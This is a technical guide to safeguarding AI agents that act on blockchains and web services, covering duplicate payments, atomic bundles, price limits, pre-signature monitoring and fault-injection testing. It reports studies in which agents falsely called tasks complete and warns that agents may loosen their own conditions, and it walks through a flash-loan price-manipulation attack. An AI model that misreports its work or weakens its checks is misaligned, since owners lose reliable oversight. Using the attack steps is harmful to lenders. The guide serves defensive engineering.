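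To resend a transaction without risking a duplicate, the agent can reuse the original transaction's number (its nonce) with a higher fee, since the network accepts each number only once per account. To cancel instead, it can send an empty transaction with the same number, but it then has to check which of the two was included in a block. On Solana, the agent can usually wait for the original to expire and then check that it never ran.

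Some web services recognise duplicate requests by an idempotency key, a unique identifier that the agent sends with each request. If the agent resends a payment request with the same key after a timeout, the service returns the original result and doesn't pay twice.

Without a key, the agent might check whether the payment exists before trying again. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) shows why this can fail. If the original request is still being processed, the agent finds no payment, just as it would if the request had been lost. An agent that always completes lost requests will sometimes duplicate delayed ones. It can avoid this by waiting before it checks, but only if it knows the longest possible delay.

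Li tested nine language models with six simulated services in 25,930 trials. When a service had completed the action but its reply was lost, the strongest models caused duplicates only 0.5 percent of the time, because they checked before retrying. When the request was still in progress, the same models caused duplicates in 56 percent of trials. Adding an optional key to every action that changes something reduced the overall duplicate rate from 28 to 4 percent. Li created these faults deliberately, so the figures don't show how often duplicates occur in practice. In 90 percent of the trials with a duplicate, the agent reported that the task was complete, so an owner can't rely on the agent to notice.

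The remaining duplicates happened because an agent left out the key on its first attempt or changed it on a retry. Liu, Liu and Lu (2026) found in *RetryBench* that wording alone can cause such a change. GPT-5.6 Luna reused the correct key in 39 of 40 decisions when the prompt labeled a second key "Alternative key string", but in only 10 of 40 when the label was "Candidate recovery key". Two other versions of GPT-5.6 reused the correct key every time. Ordinary code can attach the key automatically, so the owner doesn't have to depend on the model's choice.

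The way that code creates the key also matters. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) proposes this method:

k = hash(agent, action, content, time interval)

The same request then gets the same key, but only within one time interval. A retry just after the interval ends gets a new key and can cause a second payment. A reworded payment note also changes the key. If the owner wants two identical payments, they could share a key, and the service would make only one. It is safer to generate a random key for each intended payment, save it before the first attempt and reuse it until the outcome is known.

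### The pressure to loosen a condition

An agent instructed to repay the debt can easily treat a revert as an obstacle and raise its price tolerance, which will usually get the trade through. *Arbitrage on Decentralized Exchanges* (2025) points out that a very high tolerance ensures that a trade doesn't revert. If the agent starts at 0.5 percent and doubles its tolerance after each failure, it accepts a loss of up to 32 percent on the seventh attempt. Based on the original quote, it would then sell 1 WETH for as little as 1,695 USDC.

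Other traders can exploit an agent that raises its slippage tolerance after a revert. An attacker could push the price just below the agent's floor until the agent raises its tolerance, then use the higher tolerance to profit from a sandwich trade. *The Ghosts of Polymarket* presents evidence that some Polymarket participants already make settlements revert on purpose.

Fixed limits prevent this because the agent can't change them, no matter how often it fails. They suit any plan whose starting position is safe to keep. But in the falling-price example, a fixed tolerance of 0.5 percent leads to the loan being liquidated.

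The owner can approve a wider limit for emergencies in advance. Suppose the tolerance is 0.5 percent while the health factor is at least 1.25, and 1.5 percent when it is lower. The agent stops after three failures and watches the price. The health factor drops below 1.25 when the price reaches about 2,266 USDC, and the agent tries again with a quote of 2,261. The price falls another 1 percent, but the sale now succeeds and returns 2,232 USDC. The debt drops to 3,568, and the price would have to fall a further 33.6 percent before liquidation. The wider limit puts at most 34 USDC at risk on the sale, compared with the 145 USDC that liquidation would cost.

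The account should use the health factor reported by the lender to decide whether the wider limit applies. If the limit depended on the number of failures, an attacker could trigger it by causing reverts. If it depended on the agent's judgement of what counts as an emergency, the agent could loosen the condition to make its plan pass.

The agent can also ask a person. This is best when the cause is unclear or the owner's goal may have changed, but it takes time. In Li's tests, a simulated operator answered after 15 minutes. If each attempt in the loan example takes one minute, the owner has 32 minutes to reply, which isn't enough if the owner is asleep. The owner has to decide beforehand what the agent does if nobody answers. The emergency limit is a sensible default for the loan, while the agent should stop if the transaction is an optional investment.

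### One large bundle or several smaller ones

The agent could also sell the 1 WETH in four bundles of 0.25 WETH, each of which withdraws, sells and repays. At a steady price of 2,500 USDC, the loan becomes safer after each one:

| Bundles completed | Collateral | Debt (USDC) | Price fall to liquidation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 WETH | 5,800 | 27.5% |
| 1 | 3.75 WETH | 5,177 | 31.0% |
| 2 | 3.5 WETH | 4,554 | 34.9% |
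| 3 | 3.25 WETH | 3,931 | 39.5% |
| 4 | 3 WETH | 3,307.5 | 44.9% |

As with the sale of 2 WETH in two rounds, a failure leaves the earlier improvements in place.

Smaller trades may also be more likely to succeed, because they move the price less. The 2025 paper by Gogol and colleagues models this for arbitrage traders and finds that splitting a trade pays only if the fixed cost of each transaction is low enough. A similar rule works for the loan. Let D be the amount to sell, n the number of bundles, p(q) the chance that a bundle selling q succeeds, b the benefit of each WETH sold in time, and g the fee per bundle. Splitting is worthwhile if

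b × D × (p(D/n) − p(D)) > (n − 1) × g

Suppose a timely sale of 1 WETH avoids the liquidation loss of 145 USDC, and splitting the sale into four smaller bundles raises the chance of success from 90 to 98 percent. The expected gain from splitting is 11.6 USDC. Each bundle can cost up to 15 USDC in fees, so the three extra bundles can cost up to 45 USDC, and the single bundle is better. On a layer-2 network where a bundle costs a few cents, the four smaller bundles are better.

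Each small bundle needs its own precondition to prevent duplicates. The original precondition, a debt of at least 5,000 USDC, would let the first bundle run twice, because the debt is still 5,177 USDC after the first run. Minimum debts of 5,500, 4,900, 4,200 and 3,600 USDC would let each bundle run in turn and make any repeat revert.

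## When every step succeeds and the result is still harmful

Suppose the agent's only mistake in the loan plan is telling the lender to apply the repayment to a stranger's loan. The lender accepts this because anyone may repay anyone else's debt. All five calls succeed and the bundle takes effect. The owner still owes 5,800 USDC but has only 3 WETH of collateral, so the margin is 3.3 percent. If the plan had stopped after the sale, the margin would have been the same, but the owner would still have had the 2,492.5 USDC.

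Atomicity only rules out half-finished plans, and this one is complete. Most of the loan plan's conditions would also pass. The sale met its floor, the lender holds 3 WETH, no approvals remain and no other balance has fallen. Only the tests on the debt and the health factor would fail, and only if they name the owner as the borrower. An agent that has confused the two accounts might also put the stranger's address in its tests. If the stranger has ample collateral and owed 5,500 USDC, the debt starts above the required 5,000 and ends at 3,007.5, so every test passes. The owner's lasting rules would catch the mistake if they contain the owner's address as a fixed value.

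### Comparing a transaction with the request

*Auditable LLM Arbiter for DeFi Security* (Yao, Jagannath and colleagues, 2026), a workshop paper from the NDSS security conference, studies valid transactions that differ from what the user wanted. In one example, a user asks to repay about 35,003 USDC to the lender Compound. The proposed transaction sends the repayment to a contract whose address looks almost the same as the real one but ends differently.

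The Arbiter program reads the user's request and the proposed transaction, then runs 17 to 20 checks, depending on the service. Most use ordinary code to compare tokens, amounts, fees, deadlines and contract addresses. The other four or five use a language model, GPT-4o, to make judgements, such as whether the transaction as a whole fits the request. If a critical check fails, Arbiter rejects the transaction immediately.

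For the test, the researchers took 6,000 real Ethereum transactions from June 2025. There were 2,000 each from Compound, the exchange Uniswap, and CoW Protocol, where competing firms called solvers look for the best way to carry out a user's trade. A language model wrote a matching request for each transaction. The researchers then created bad versions by changing one thing at a time, such as the token or the deadline. Filtering left 18,000 pairs of requests and transactions, of which a checker should accept 4,500 and reject 13,500.

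| Method | Correct on Compound | Correct on CoW Protocol | Correct on Uniswap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arbiter | 97.4% | 96.2% | 99.9% |
| Ordinary code only | 44.1% | 83.2% | 66.1% |
| One question to GPT-4o | 64.3% | 61.5% | 69.2% |
| Majority of five GPT-4o answers | 69.7% | 61.7% | 70.1% |
| Five GPT-4o steps in sequence | 61.7% | 60.1% | 72.5% |

Combining code with GPT-4o makes sense because code can't interpret a request very well and GPT-4o makes mistakes with addresses and decimal places. But the other methods are easy to beat. A program that rejected everything would be right 75 percent of the time on the full set, and only one of the twelve results below Arbiter's row is better than that.

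Arbiter accepted 3 percent or less of the bad transactions on each service. Its false alarms could be a bigger problem, because bad transactions are presumably much rarer in practice than in the test. On CoW Protocol, it rejected 9.4 percent of the good orders. If one order in 100 were bad, it would reject about 93 good orders for every 10 bad ones, and users might start to ignore it. With the same share of bad transactions on Compound, it would reject only about 4 good ones for every 10 bad ones.

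The requests also state unusually exact amounts, because the language model had to copy every number from the transaction. An owner who writes "make my loan safer" gives a checker much less to compare. Arbiter's coded checks don't compare the borrower, so only GPT-4o could catch a repayment to a stranger's loan, and it couldn't do so reliably if the request didn't say whose loan to repay.

Some of the labels are questionable too. One request asks to repay 6.287122 USDC through a private channel and skip the price checks. The transaction repays exactly that amount to the right contract, but the test's correct answer is to reject it, because the wording suggests an attempt to profit from other people's trades. But private submission is also an ordinary defence against sandwich trades, and a repayment involves no trade whose price needs checking. Cases like this test whether Arbiter recognises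 suspicious wording rather than whether it can check that a transaction does what the user wants.

Yao and colleagues acknowledge that experts must design the checks by hand for each service, which can take weeks. Arbiter takes 5 to 7 seconds per transaction, less than the time between two Ethereum blocks.

### No pause in which to intervene

Suppose the loan agent confuses the lender with a look-alike contract. With separate transactions, one per block, it approves the wrong contract in the fourth step and pays it in the fifth. A monitoring program has about 12 seconds between the two to detect the unknown address and stop the payment. Stopping it would leave the loan stuck at 3.3 percent, but the owner would keep the 2,492.5 USDC. In a bundle, the approval and the payment take effect together, so the program can detect them only after the money is gone.

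The drawback of this protection is that a liquidator could use the same 12 seconds, so the owner can't reserve the pause for the monitor.

In *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains*, a survey of 317 works, Algithami (2026) argues that atomic composition and irreversible changes make failures worse once a transaction is on the blockchain. The work cited for this claim is about language models using tools, not smart contracts. The argument still holds for the loan, because all five calls must be correct for a good result, and a bundle with one harmful call executes all five before anyone can react.

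Completed transactions can rarely be reversed. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors of AI Harm* (Marino and Juels, 2025) contrasts this with conventional finance, where banks can often reverse a payment to the wrong recipient. The paper notes that the issuers of some dollar tokens can freeze or confiscate funds, but an owner can't count on an issuer acting before a thief exchanges the tokens for something else.

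On 12 March 2026, a person using Aave's website exchanged about $50.4 million of USDT deposits for 327 AAVE deposit tokens worth about $36,000, according to Crypto Valley Journal's *Aave user swaps $50 million in USDT into $36,000 with a single trade*. They used a feature that exchanges one kind of collateral for another without closing the loan, and the blockchain recorded the transaction as successful.

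An output floor based on the quote would not have stopped the trade, because the trader received more than twice the quoted amount. The quote offered fewer than 140 AAVE, when the market price implied about 450,000, because the exchange had far too little of the token for an order of this size. Selling 1 percent of the amount first would probably have revealed the problem at a hundredth of the cost. Splitting a plan at points where it is safe to stop therefore limits the damage from a bad plan as well as from a failed one.

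### Whether review can happen before the signature

A defender of bundles can reply that a monitor doesn't need a pause between steps if it can check the whole bundle before anyone signs. Checking the whole bundle is often better than watching the steps one by one. A monitor that has seen only the withdrawal can't tell whether the agent intends to repay the owner's loan or a stranger's, but a reviewer who has all five calls can see the borrower's address before any money moves. Cordon relies on the same advantage when it checks a finished task before releasing its effects.

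For this to work, the reviewer must see exactly the calls that the account will execute. Otherwise the agent could show one bundle and sign another. Algithami proposes a procedure for agents in which a separate program issues a signed approval:

1. The agent writes a structured request that states, for example, which token to sell and the least it will accept.
2. A separate policy program checks the request. If it approves, it signs a record that contains the request's hash and an expiry time.
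3. The service that holds the signing key checks the record's signature, hash and expiry before it signs a transaction.

However, the hash covers only the request, not the calls that the blockchain executes. If the agent makes a mistake when turning an approved request into calls, the hash stays the same. The policy program should therefore approve the calls as well, or the signing service should build them itself. The proposed format also supports only swaps, transfers and delegations, so the loan plan would need an extension for withdrawals and repayments.

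The reviewer also needs a source other than the agent for information about what the owner wants. An agent that wrongly believes the stranger's loan belongs to the owner will describe its plan accurately and still mislead the reviewer.

If a reviewer takes fifteen minutes to approve the loan plan, its output floor may by then be far from the market price. The reviewer can instead approve fixed calls and a range for the floor, and a program can choose a value within that range just before signing. Even then, the bundle may run in a different state from the one the reviewer saw simulated.

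People are also poor at this kind of review. *TxSum* (2025) reports, based on interviews with 16 blockchain users, that signing transactions without understanding them is widespread, even among experienced users. Newcomers had trouble with an approval followed by a swap, which is only two of the loan plan's five steps. In the $50 million trade, the website showed a warning and made the user tick a box. According to ABC Money's *Aave Swap Loss Triggers New $50M Safety Feature* (2026), the text beside the box mentioned a potential loss of 100 percent. ABC Money also reports that Aave then announced a feature that blocks swaps with a price impact above 25 percent unless the user turns the feature off. An agent's owner could put that limit in the account's rules, where the agent can't turn it off.

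### How attackers use the same guarantee

Atomicity makes flash loans possible. These loans need no collateral because the borrower has to return the money before the transaction ends. If the borrower can't, the transaction reverts, which undoes the loan, so the lender has no risk of default, as *Attacking the DeFi Ecosystem with Flash Loans for Fun and Profit* (2020) explains. Anyone who can write a suitable transaction can therefore briefly control millions of dollars.

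The pool from the sandwich example, with 1,000 WETH and 2,500,000 USDC, shows how an attacker can use this. Suppose a careless lender takes its WETH price directly from that pool and lends up to 80 percent of the collateral's value. Ignoring fees, the attacker puts these steps in one transaction:

| Step | Attacker's USDC | Attacker's WETH | Pool's price (USDC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take a flash loan | 2,500,000 | 0 | 2,500 |
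| Buy WETH from the pool | 0 | 500 | 10,000 |
| Deposit 100 WETH with the careless lender and borrow | 800,000 | 400 | 10,000 |
| Sell 400 WETH to the pool | 3,022,222 | 0 | 3,086 |
| Repay the flash loan | 522,222 | 0 | 3,086 |

The attacker keeps 522,222 USDC and never repays the 800,000. The careless lender is left with 100 WETH, worth 250,000 at the real price.

If the lender had used a sound price of 2,500, it would have lent only 200,000 USDC. The attacker would then have been 77,778 short when the flash loan came due, and the whole transaction would have reverted. The failed attempt would have cost only the network fee, about 15 USDC at the loan example's maximum, and simulating the transaction first could have avoided even that. *Flashot* (2021) also notes that trial and error costs little. A failed plan leaves the attacker's money where it was, which is the same protection the loan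 agent's owner wants.

A flash loan can't fund the sandwich trade described earlier, because the attacker would have to repay the loan before the victim's sale, which is a separate transaction. Flash loans suit attacks that fit entirely into one transaction, and these have been costly. *Security Analysis of DeFi* (2022) lists losses of $130 million at Cream Finance in October 2021 and $182 million at Beanstalk Farms in April 2022.

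Automation makes such attacks easier to find. *Attacking the DeFi Ecosystem with Flash Loans for Fun and Profit* found that a program could choose the best amounts for an attack in less than 13 milliseconds, and that two real attacks could have made profits of more than $829,500 and $1.1 million with the best amounts. Marino and Juels cite several studies from 2025 and 2026 of AI agents that exploit contracts. In *CyberChainBench*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) report that the best agent scored 43.7 percent at exploiting real flaws but only 23.4 percent at repairing them.

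Flash loans also have ordinary uses, such as refinancing a debt or exchanging collateral. *Balancing Security and Liquidity* (2025) puts their volume on platforms like Aave at $12.3 billion in 2023. A flash loan could help the loan agent when the price falls below about 2,417 USDC per WETH. Below that price, 3 WETH no longer support a debt of 5,800, so the lender would refuse the plan's first step. With a flash loan, the agent can repay part of the debt first, then withdraw 1 WETH, sell it and return the flash loan. The emergency sale in the falling-price example happens at about 2,238 USDC, so it would need a flash loan, spare cash or smaller bundles.

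### Controls for the remaining risks

Algithami sorts systems for blockchain agents into four levels. At L0, the agent has the private key and can sign anything. L1 adds rules that the blockchain enforces, such as spending limits and lists of allowed contracts and functions. L2 requires a separate policy program to approve each request and simulate it before signing. L3 protects the signing key with special hardware or splits it among several parties, and requires several approvals for high-risk actions. The survey rates the remaining risk as "low" at L2 and "very low" at L3 if an attacker controls only part of the system, but doesn't measure the risk at either level.

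An atomic bundle is possible at every level, including L0, where a thief with the key could empty the account in one. The other controls limit harms that atomicity does not:

| Control | Level | Harm it limits | What can still happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending limit | L1 | The size of the loss when a completed bundle is wrong | A wrong payment below the limit |
| Allowed contracts and recipients | L1 | Payments to unknown or look-alike addresses | A repayment to a stranger's loan at an allowed lender |
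| Key with a narrow scope and an expiry time | L1 | What a thief or a manipulated agent can do, and for how long | Misuse within the scope before the key expires |
| Mandatory simulation | L2 | Harmful results that are visible before the signature | A bad result that nobody compares with the owner's goal |
| Human approval above a threshold | L3 | Large mistakes that satisfy every written rule | Careless approval, or many payments below the threshold |

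A spending limit has to apply to the total of all the calls in a bundle, since ten payments of $1,000 can each pass a limit of $5,000. It also needs a reliable way to value what the agent spends. An agent named Lobstar Wilde sent a stranger 53 million of its own tokens when it meant to send a small gift. ITC.ua's *Криптовалютный ИИ-агент по ошибке подарил попрошайке $442 000 вместо $350*, a Russian-language report, values the tokens at about $250,000 when sent and $442,000 at a later peak, but the recipient sold them for about $40,000. When a token is this hard to value, a limit on the number of tokens is safer than one in dollars.

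A list of allowed contracts would stop a payment to the look-alike lender but not a repayment to a stranger's loan, because that call goes to the right lender with the wrong borrower's address. To stop both, the rule must also check the borrower's address in the call.

A system that simulates the bundle and only checks for reverts would also approve a repayment to the stranger's loan, because the repayment completes without reverting. To catch the error, the policy program has to compare the owner's simulated debt with the expected 3,307.5 USDC.

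Withdrawing the agent's authority can't interrupt a bundle, but it can prevent the next one. If c is the most a bundle can lose, n the number of bundles the agent can send before someone stops it, and B its spending limit for the day, the loss is at most

min(B, n × c)

If losses are limited to $5,000 per bundle, the agent submits one bundle a minute, and the monitor takes five minutes to react, the owner can lose $25,000. This assumes the limit counts every way of losing money, including withdrawing some collateral and leaving the rest open to liquidation.

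*Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) recommends keeping fixed limits as close to the wallet as possible and handling questions of meaning with logs, warning thresholds and human review. This division suits the loan plan. The account's code can enforce a spending limit or a fixed borrower, but it can't determine whether the owner would still want to sell after reading the day's news. However, *SoK* (2026), a survey of agents in commerce, warns that requiring several signatures for approval can be too slow for high-frequency trading.

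Algithami's sample settings for a cautious agent limit each transaction to $10,000 and the daily total to $50,000. They also require simulation, and human approval for any transaction above $5,000. The agent could therefore send ten transactions of $5,000 in a day without human approval. Applying the approval threshold to the day's total would close this gap.

The same settings allow swaps, deposits and withdrawals but don't list repayments. If the system permits only listed actions and the loan agent sends its steps separately, the agent could withdraw and sell the WETH but then be blocked from repaying the debt. The control itself would leave the loan stuck at 3.3 percent. With an atomic bundle, the blocked repayment would also reverse the withdrawal and the sale, or a check before signing would reject the plan.

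## Testing the control before relying on it

The loan plan depends on account code that undoes all five calls after any failure, and on nine conditions that force a failure when something is wrong. One bad setting can disable either safeguard, and nobody would notice as long as the plan kept succeeding. The developer therefore has to make the plan fail on purpose, on a local copy of the chain where no real money is at risk.

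### Setting up a test

Foundry, a toolkit for testing Ethereum contracts, includes Anvil, a program that can copy a live chain as it stood at a chosen block. On this copy, the developer gives the smart account the loan from the example, 0.05 ether for fees and 3,000 USDC that the plan must not touch, and sets the price of WETH to 2,500 USDC. Foundry's *RPC method reference* lists the commands for saving and restoring the state, changing balances and moving the clock. Each test has five steps:

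1. Prepare the case, for example by having another account repay part of the debt, and save the state.
2. Send an empty transaction from the account, in a block with a fixed time, and record the resulting state as the baseline.
3. Restore the saved state.
4. Run the bundle with the forced failure, in a block with the same time.
5. Compare the result with the baseline.

The debt grows by about 0.0001 USDC per block even if the bundle does nothing, so comparing it with the starting debt would show a false difference. The empty transaction avoids this, and it uses one sequence number, as the failed bundle does. After a revert, the state may differ from the baseline only by the fee and any delegation the transaction carried.

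The comparison should cover every account so that it catches approvals of unexpected addresses. Foundry's *getStateDiff* describes a command that lists all net changes to balances, sequence numbers and stored values.

### The test matrix

The control passes only if the bundle in every row below reverts with the expected error and leaves the state matching the baseline. The last column gives the harm that would result if the bundle did not revert.

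| What fails | How to force it | Harm without a revert |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal | The lender rejects the call | None yet |
| Approval of the exchange | The WETH contract rejects the call | 1 WETH outside the lender |
| Sale | The exchange rejects the call | 1 WETH outside the lender, one open permission |
| Approval of the lender | The USDC contract rejects the call | 2,492.5 USDC outside the lender |
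| Repayment | The lender rejects the call | 2,492.5 USDC outside the lender, one open permission |
| Starting debt of at least 5,000 USDC | Another account repays 900 USDC first | A sale the owner may no longer need |
| Output floor of 2,480 USDC | Another account repays 500 USDC, and the exchange pays only 2,000 | A loss of about 490 USDC |
| Deadline of two minutes | The block arrives after three minutes | A sale based on an old price |
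| Final debt of at most 3,320 USDC | The bundle repays only 1,600 USDC | A debt of 4,200 USDC |
| Collateral of at least 3 WETH | An extra call withdraws 0.5 WETH to a stranger | A loss of 1,250 USDC |
| Health factor of at least 1.38 | An extra call withdraws 1 WETH, with the collateral limit switched off | A margin of 17.3 percent |
| No permission left for the exchange | The bundle approves 2 WETH | An open permission for 1 WETH |
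| No permission left for the lender | The bundle approves 3,000 USDC | An open permission for 507.5 USDC |
| No other balance lower | The exchange pays a stranger, and the repayment uses the reserve | A loss of 2,492.5 USDC |

The developer also has to run the plan unaltered, because a bundle that always reverts would otherwise pass the whole matrix. This run should succeed and leave 3 WETH of collateral, a debt of 3,307.5 USDC, no open permissions and the full reserve.

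To force a step to fail on Anvil, the developer can replace a contract's code with a version that rejects the call. In a Foundry test, the *mockCallRevert* command makes the call fail without replacing the code. Either way, the contract rejects the call before doing any work, so the developer also needs to test an exchange that takes the WETH and then fails. The developer can create that case by making the USDC contract reject the exchange's payment.

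All five calls have to go through the account's batch function. If a test program makes them separately, Foundry may run each one as its own transaction, and the test won't cover the bundle.

Running out of gas can stop the plan at points that the matrix doesn't cover. The developer can run the plan with gas limits from 100,000 to 600,000 in steps of 10,000, which takes 51 runs. Each run should end with either the original loan unchanged or the plan completed.

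### Testing each condition alone

A revert doesn't prove that the intended condition caused it. The developer should therefore rerun each case without the condition it tests. The bundle should now succeed and cause the harm in the last column. If it still reverts, another check stopped it.

For example, the precondition on the starting debt exists to stop a repeated plan, but the test in the matrix is a repayment of 900 USDC by another account, which violates only that precondition. Running the plan twice would not isolate the precondition, because the second run would leave only 2 WETH with the lender and the collateral limit would stop it even if the precondition were missing.

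The health factor limit can't fail alone in this plan. The lender allows the withdrawal only if the remaining 3 WETH support the starting debt, which is at least 5,000 USDC. With at least 3 WETH still there at the end and a debt of at most 3,320,

final health factor ≥ 5,000 / 3,320 ≈ 1.51

which is above the limit of 1.38. This assumes that no call in the bundle changes the price the lender uses. The limit is still useful as a backup, but the developer has to switch off the collateral limit to test it.

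### Failures around the bundle

The tests so far cover the contracts. The next ones also cover the wallet, the agent and the program that sets the limits.

| Test | How to run it | What counts as a pass |
|---|---|---|
| Swallowed failure | Make the sale revert, then make an approval return "false", then put an address without code in the plan | The whole bundle reverts each time |
| No atomic support | Have a test wallet report "unsupported", then "ready" with nobody there to approve the upgrade | The agent sends nothing and tells the owner why |
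| Changed price | Simulate at 2,500 USDC, then let another account trade before the bundle runs | After a fall of 0.3 percent, the sale returns 2,485 USDC and the plan completes; after a fall of 1 percent, it reverts |
| Stale oracle | Set an age limit of 65 minutes and test prices that are 60 and 70 minutes old | The program accepts the first price; with the second, it sets no floor and the agent sends nothing |
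| Lost response | Let the bundle succeed but discard the reply to the agent | The agent finds the finished plan and sells no more WETH |
| Reorganisation | Replace the last block with one that has the bundle, one that has a large trade before it, and one without it | The agent's record matches the chain each time, and it never signs a second plan while the first could still run |

Inspecting the calls in successful runs also helps to find swallowed failures. Foundry's *stopAndReturnStateDiff* returns a record that marks each call that reverted. If the transaction succeeded, the only marked calls should be ones that the developer made optional. The record won't reveal a token that returned "false", but Foundry's *mockCall* can make a contract return that value for a test. By default, *mockCall* adds code to an empty address, so it would invalidate a test of an address without code.

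In the lost-response test, the developer can use an Anvil command to look up a transaction by its sender and sequence number. The agent shouldn't depend on this command, because it isn't part of Ethereum's standard set. Instead, the agent should save the transaction's identifier before sending the transaction and use that to look up the receipt.

### Fuzzing and invariant testing

Fuzzing runs a program on random inputs to find failures that nobody thought to test for. Invariant testing runs random sequences of calls and checks after each call that a given statement is still true. The sample settings in Foundry's *Invariant Testing* specify 256 sequences of 100 calls each, or 25,600 calls in total.

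Random calls would mostly be meaningless, so the developer writes a handler, a contract that turns random numbers into plausible actions. For the loan, these could include running the plan with a random amount, running it with a failure at a random step, repaying part of the debt from a stranger's account, and trading in the exchange's pool. The handler also tracks the total WETH sold and USDC repaid. After every call, the owner's collateral and debt should match these totals, apart from interest, no permission should remain open, and the reserve should still hold 3,000 USDC.

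The handler should compare the health factor just before and just after each plan. "The health factor never falls" would be a poor invariant, since a falling price can lower it when the agent has done nothing wrong.

Some settings can make a weak test look thorough. According to ZKsync's *Invariant Testing*, a guide to a modified version of Foundry, calls that revert still count towards the length of a sequence. If 95 percent of 25,600 calls revert because the handler chose impossible amounts, only 1,280 do anything. The handler should count how often each action succeeds. It also has to catch the bundle's revert, or the revert will undo the count too.

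Foundry can check the invariant less often to save time, but its guide warns that this can miss a problem that appears and disappears between checks. A later call could repair a stranded loan before the next check, so the loan test should check after every call. Foundry can also add random delays between calls, which helps test deadlines and oracle ages.

Another mode searches for the largest value of a chosen number. The developer could choose the owner's loss on a successful sale of 1 WETH, with the market price fixed at 2,500 USDC. Excluding the exchange's fee, this loss should never exceed 12.5 USDC, the difference between the expected return and the floor. If the search finds a larger loss, one of the conditions is incomplete.

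Recon, which makes testing software, offers a framework for running the same invariants in two other fuzzers, Echidna and Medusa. All of these tools can detect only breaches of rules that someone has written down.

### Injecting faults into ordinary tools

A developer can't copy a hotel's booking system, but can put a proxy between the agent and its tools, or build a test version of each service. The proxy passes requests on and causes faults at chosen moments. *Atomix* uses five types of fault, shown here for the travel plan:

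| Fault | What the proxy or test service does | What counts as a pass |
|---|---|---|
| Before the call | Returns an error without contacting the hotel | One booking after a retry, or none and a clean abort |
| After the effect, before the reply | Lets the hotel make the booking but discards the confirmation | Exactly one booking |
| During compensation | Makes the hotel's cancellation fail after the car booking has failed | The flight is cancelled, the email is unsent, and the hotel booking is on a list of unresolved effects |
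| Duplicate delivery | Delivers the same booking request twice | Exactly one booking |
| Timeout | Gives no answer, while the booking may complete later or never | One booking, or a report that the outcome is unknown |

The first two faults should look identical to the agent. An agent that always retries would pass the first test and fail the second, while one that never retries could do the reverse. Li included such pairs in the tests described earlier and judged each run from a record of what the services actually did. *Callability Is Not Operability* (2026) also injects faults into agents' tools and takes its results from stored state. It distinguishes runs that stopped safely from runs that failed unnecessarily.

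The tests need to use the same instructions and client software that the agent will use in service. When Li removed a sentence telling agents to do everything exactly once, duplicates rose from 12 to 22 percent for faults that the agent could have resolved by checking. Some client software also retries failed requests without telling the agent. With this behaviour added, the share of runs in which every action happened exactly once fell from 72 to 50 percent.

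Compensation needs its own test because a system can report a clean abort when a cancellation has failed. *Atomix* labelled all 600 runs correctly when 30 percent of compensations failed. With its labelling feature switched off, it reported 36 unresolved runs as clean.

These five types don't include replies that are wrong but look valid. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues, 2026) describes a proxy that can also alter replies. It works with the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools. The researchers based their mix of faults on 57,240 discussion threads from public software projects, and about 19 percent of the faults were replies with wrong or malformed content. The mix probably contains too many permanent faults, since people are more likely to report a problem that keeps happening.

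With these faults, agents still finished about 93 percent of 450 runs, but their average task-completion score fell from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10. A language model gave the scores, so they are less reliable than a check of stored state, but the drop is large enough to show that finishing a run is a poor criterion for passing. The larger of the two models tested was no more robust than the smaller one.

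No fault occurred in 55 of the runs, often because the agent never called a tool. Excluding these runs increased the measured drop in score from 60 to 67 percent. A developer should therefore record whether each planned fault occurred and exclude the trials where it didn't.

### What 500 clean trials prove

Suppose the true failure rate is p. The chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. A standard 95 percent confidence interval allows a 2.5 percent chance of error at each end, so for 500 trials its upper limit satisfies

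(1 − p)⁵⁰⁰ = 0.025

p = 1 − 0.025^(1/500) ≈ 0.0074

If a developer runs 500 trials and sees no failures, the two-sided 95 percent confidence interval for the true failure rate still extends up to about 0.7 percent. A one-sided 95 percent upper limit would be 0.6 percent. Lowering the two-sided limit to 0.1 percent would take about 3,700 trials without a failure.

*Atomix* reports this interval for its 500 emails without a leak, but the total combines five causes of failure with 100 trials each. For any one cause, zero leaks in 100 trials is consistent with a leak rate of up to 3.6 percent.

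The trials also have to be independent. Running the same contract test 500 times on the same copy of the chain gives the same answer each time and counts as one trial. Language models vary more, but trials based on the same task still tend to succeed or fail together. Li allows for this with an effective number of trials,

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where m is the average number of trials per task and ρ measures how strongly their results are related. If 500 trials come from five tasks and ρ is 0.1, they are worth only about 46 independent ones, and the upper limit rises to 7.7 percent. A developer who sees no failures can't estimate ρ from those results and has to assume a value. More tasks are therefore usually worth more than more repeats.

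The limit applies only to the faults tested, and it measures how often the agent fails once a fault has occurred. If a reply gets lost in 2 percent of real calls and the agent then fails at most 0.74 percent of the time, lost replies cause a failure in at most 0.015 percent of calls. A type of fault that nobody injected could cause a failure every time it occurs. If a trial fails and the developer changes the system, the count has to restart at zero.

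### Figures to watch in operation

| Figure | How to count it | What to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Revert rate by cause | Reverts from each cause, divided by all bundles sent | More price failures suggest that the agent signs too slowly or the floor is too tight; a balance or permission failure suggests a faulty plan |
| Conditions loosened | Bundles with weaker limits than the standard ones, including the emergency limit | Any change that the owner didn't approve, or frequent use of the emergency limit |
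| Unresolved effects | Payments, bookings and messages with an unknown outcome or a failed compensation | The age of the oldest one, as well as the total |
| False reports of success | Tasks the agent called complete, checked against the chain or the service's records | Any at all |

A falling revert rate can mean that a condition has disappeared from the bundles. If 2 percent of bundles normally revert, the chance of 200 in a row without a revert is only 1.8 percent, assuming independence, so someone should check the conditions after such a run. The owner can also test the control once a month by sending a small bundle with an impossible price floor, such as 3,000 USDC per WETH when the price is 2,500, and confirming that it reverts.

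### Evidence for a reviewer

A reviewer should be able to repeat the tests without the developer's help, and should ask for:

- The block number, the software versions and the random seed used for fuzzing.
- The address of the live account's code, to confirm that it matches the tested code.
- The full matrix with the state differences, including the runs with each condition removed.
- The agent's model version and instructions, the number of tasks and trials for each fault, and proof that the faults occurred.
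- The failures that the tests found and the changes that followed. If there were none, the tests were probably too easy.
- A list of everyone who can change the conditions, and a rule for repeating the tests after a new model, new instructions or a contract upgrade.

The reviewer should rerun several rows and add at least one fault that the developer hasn't seen.
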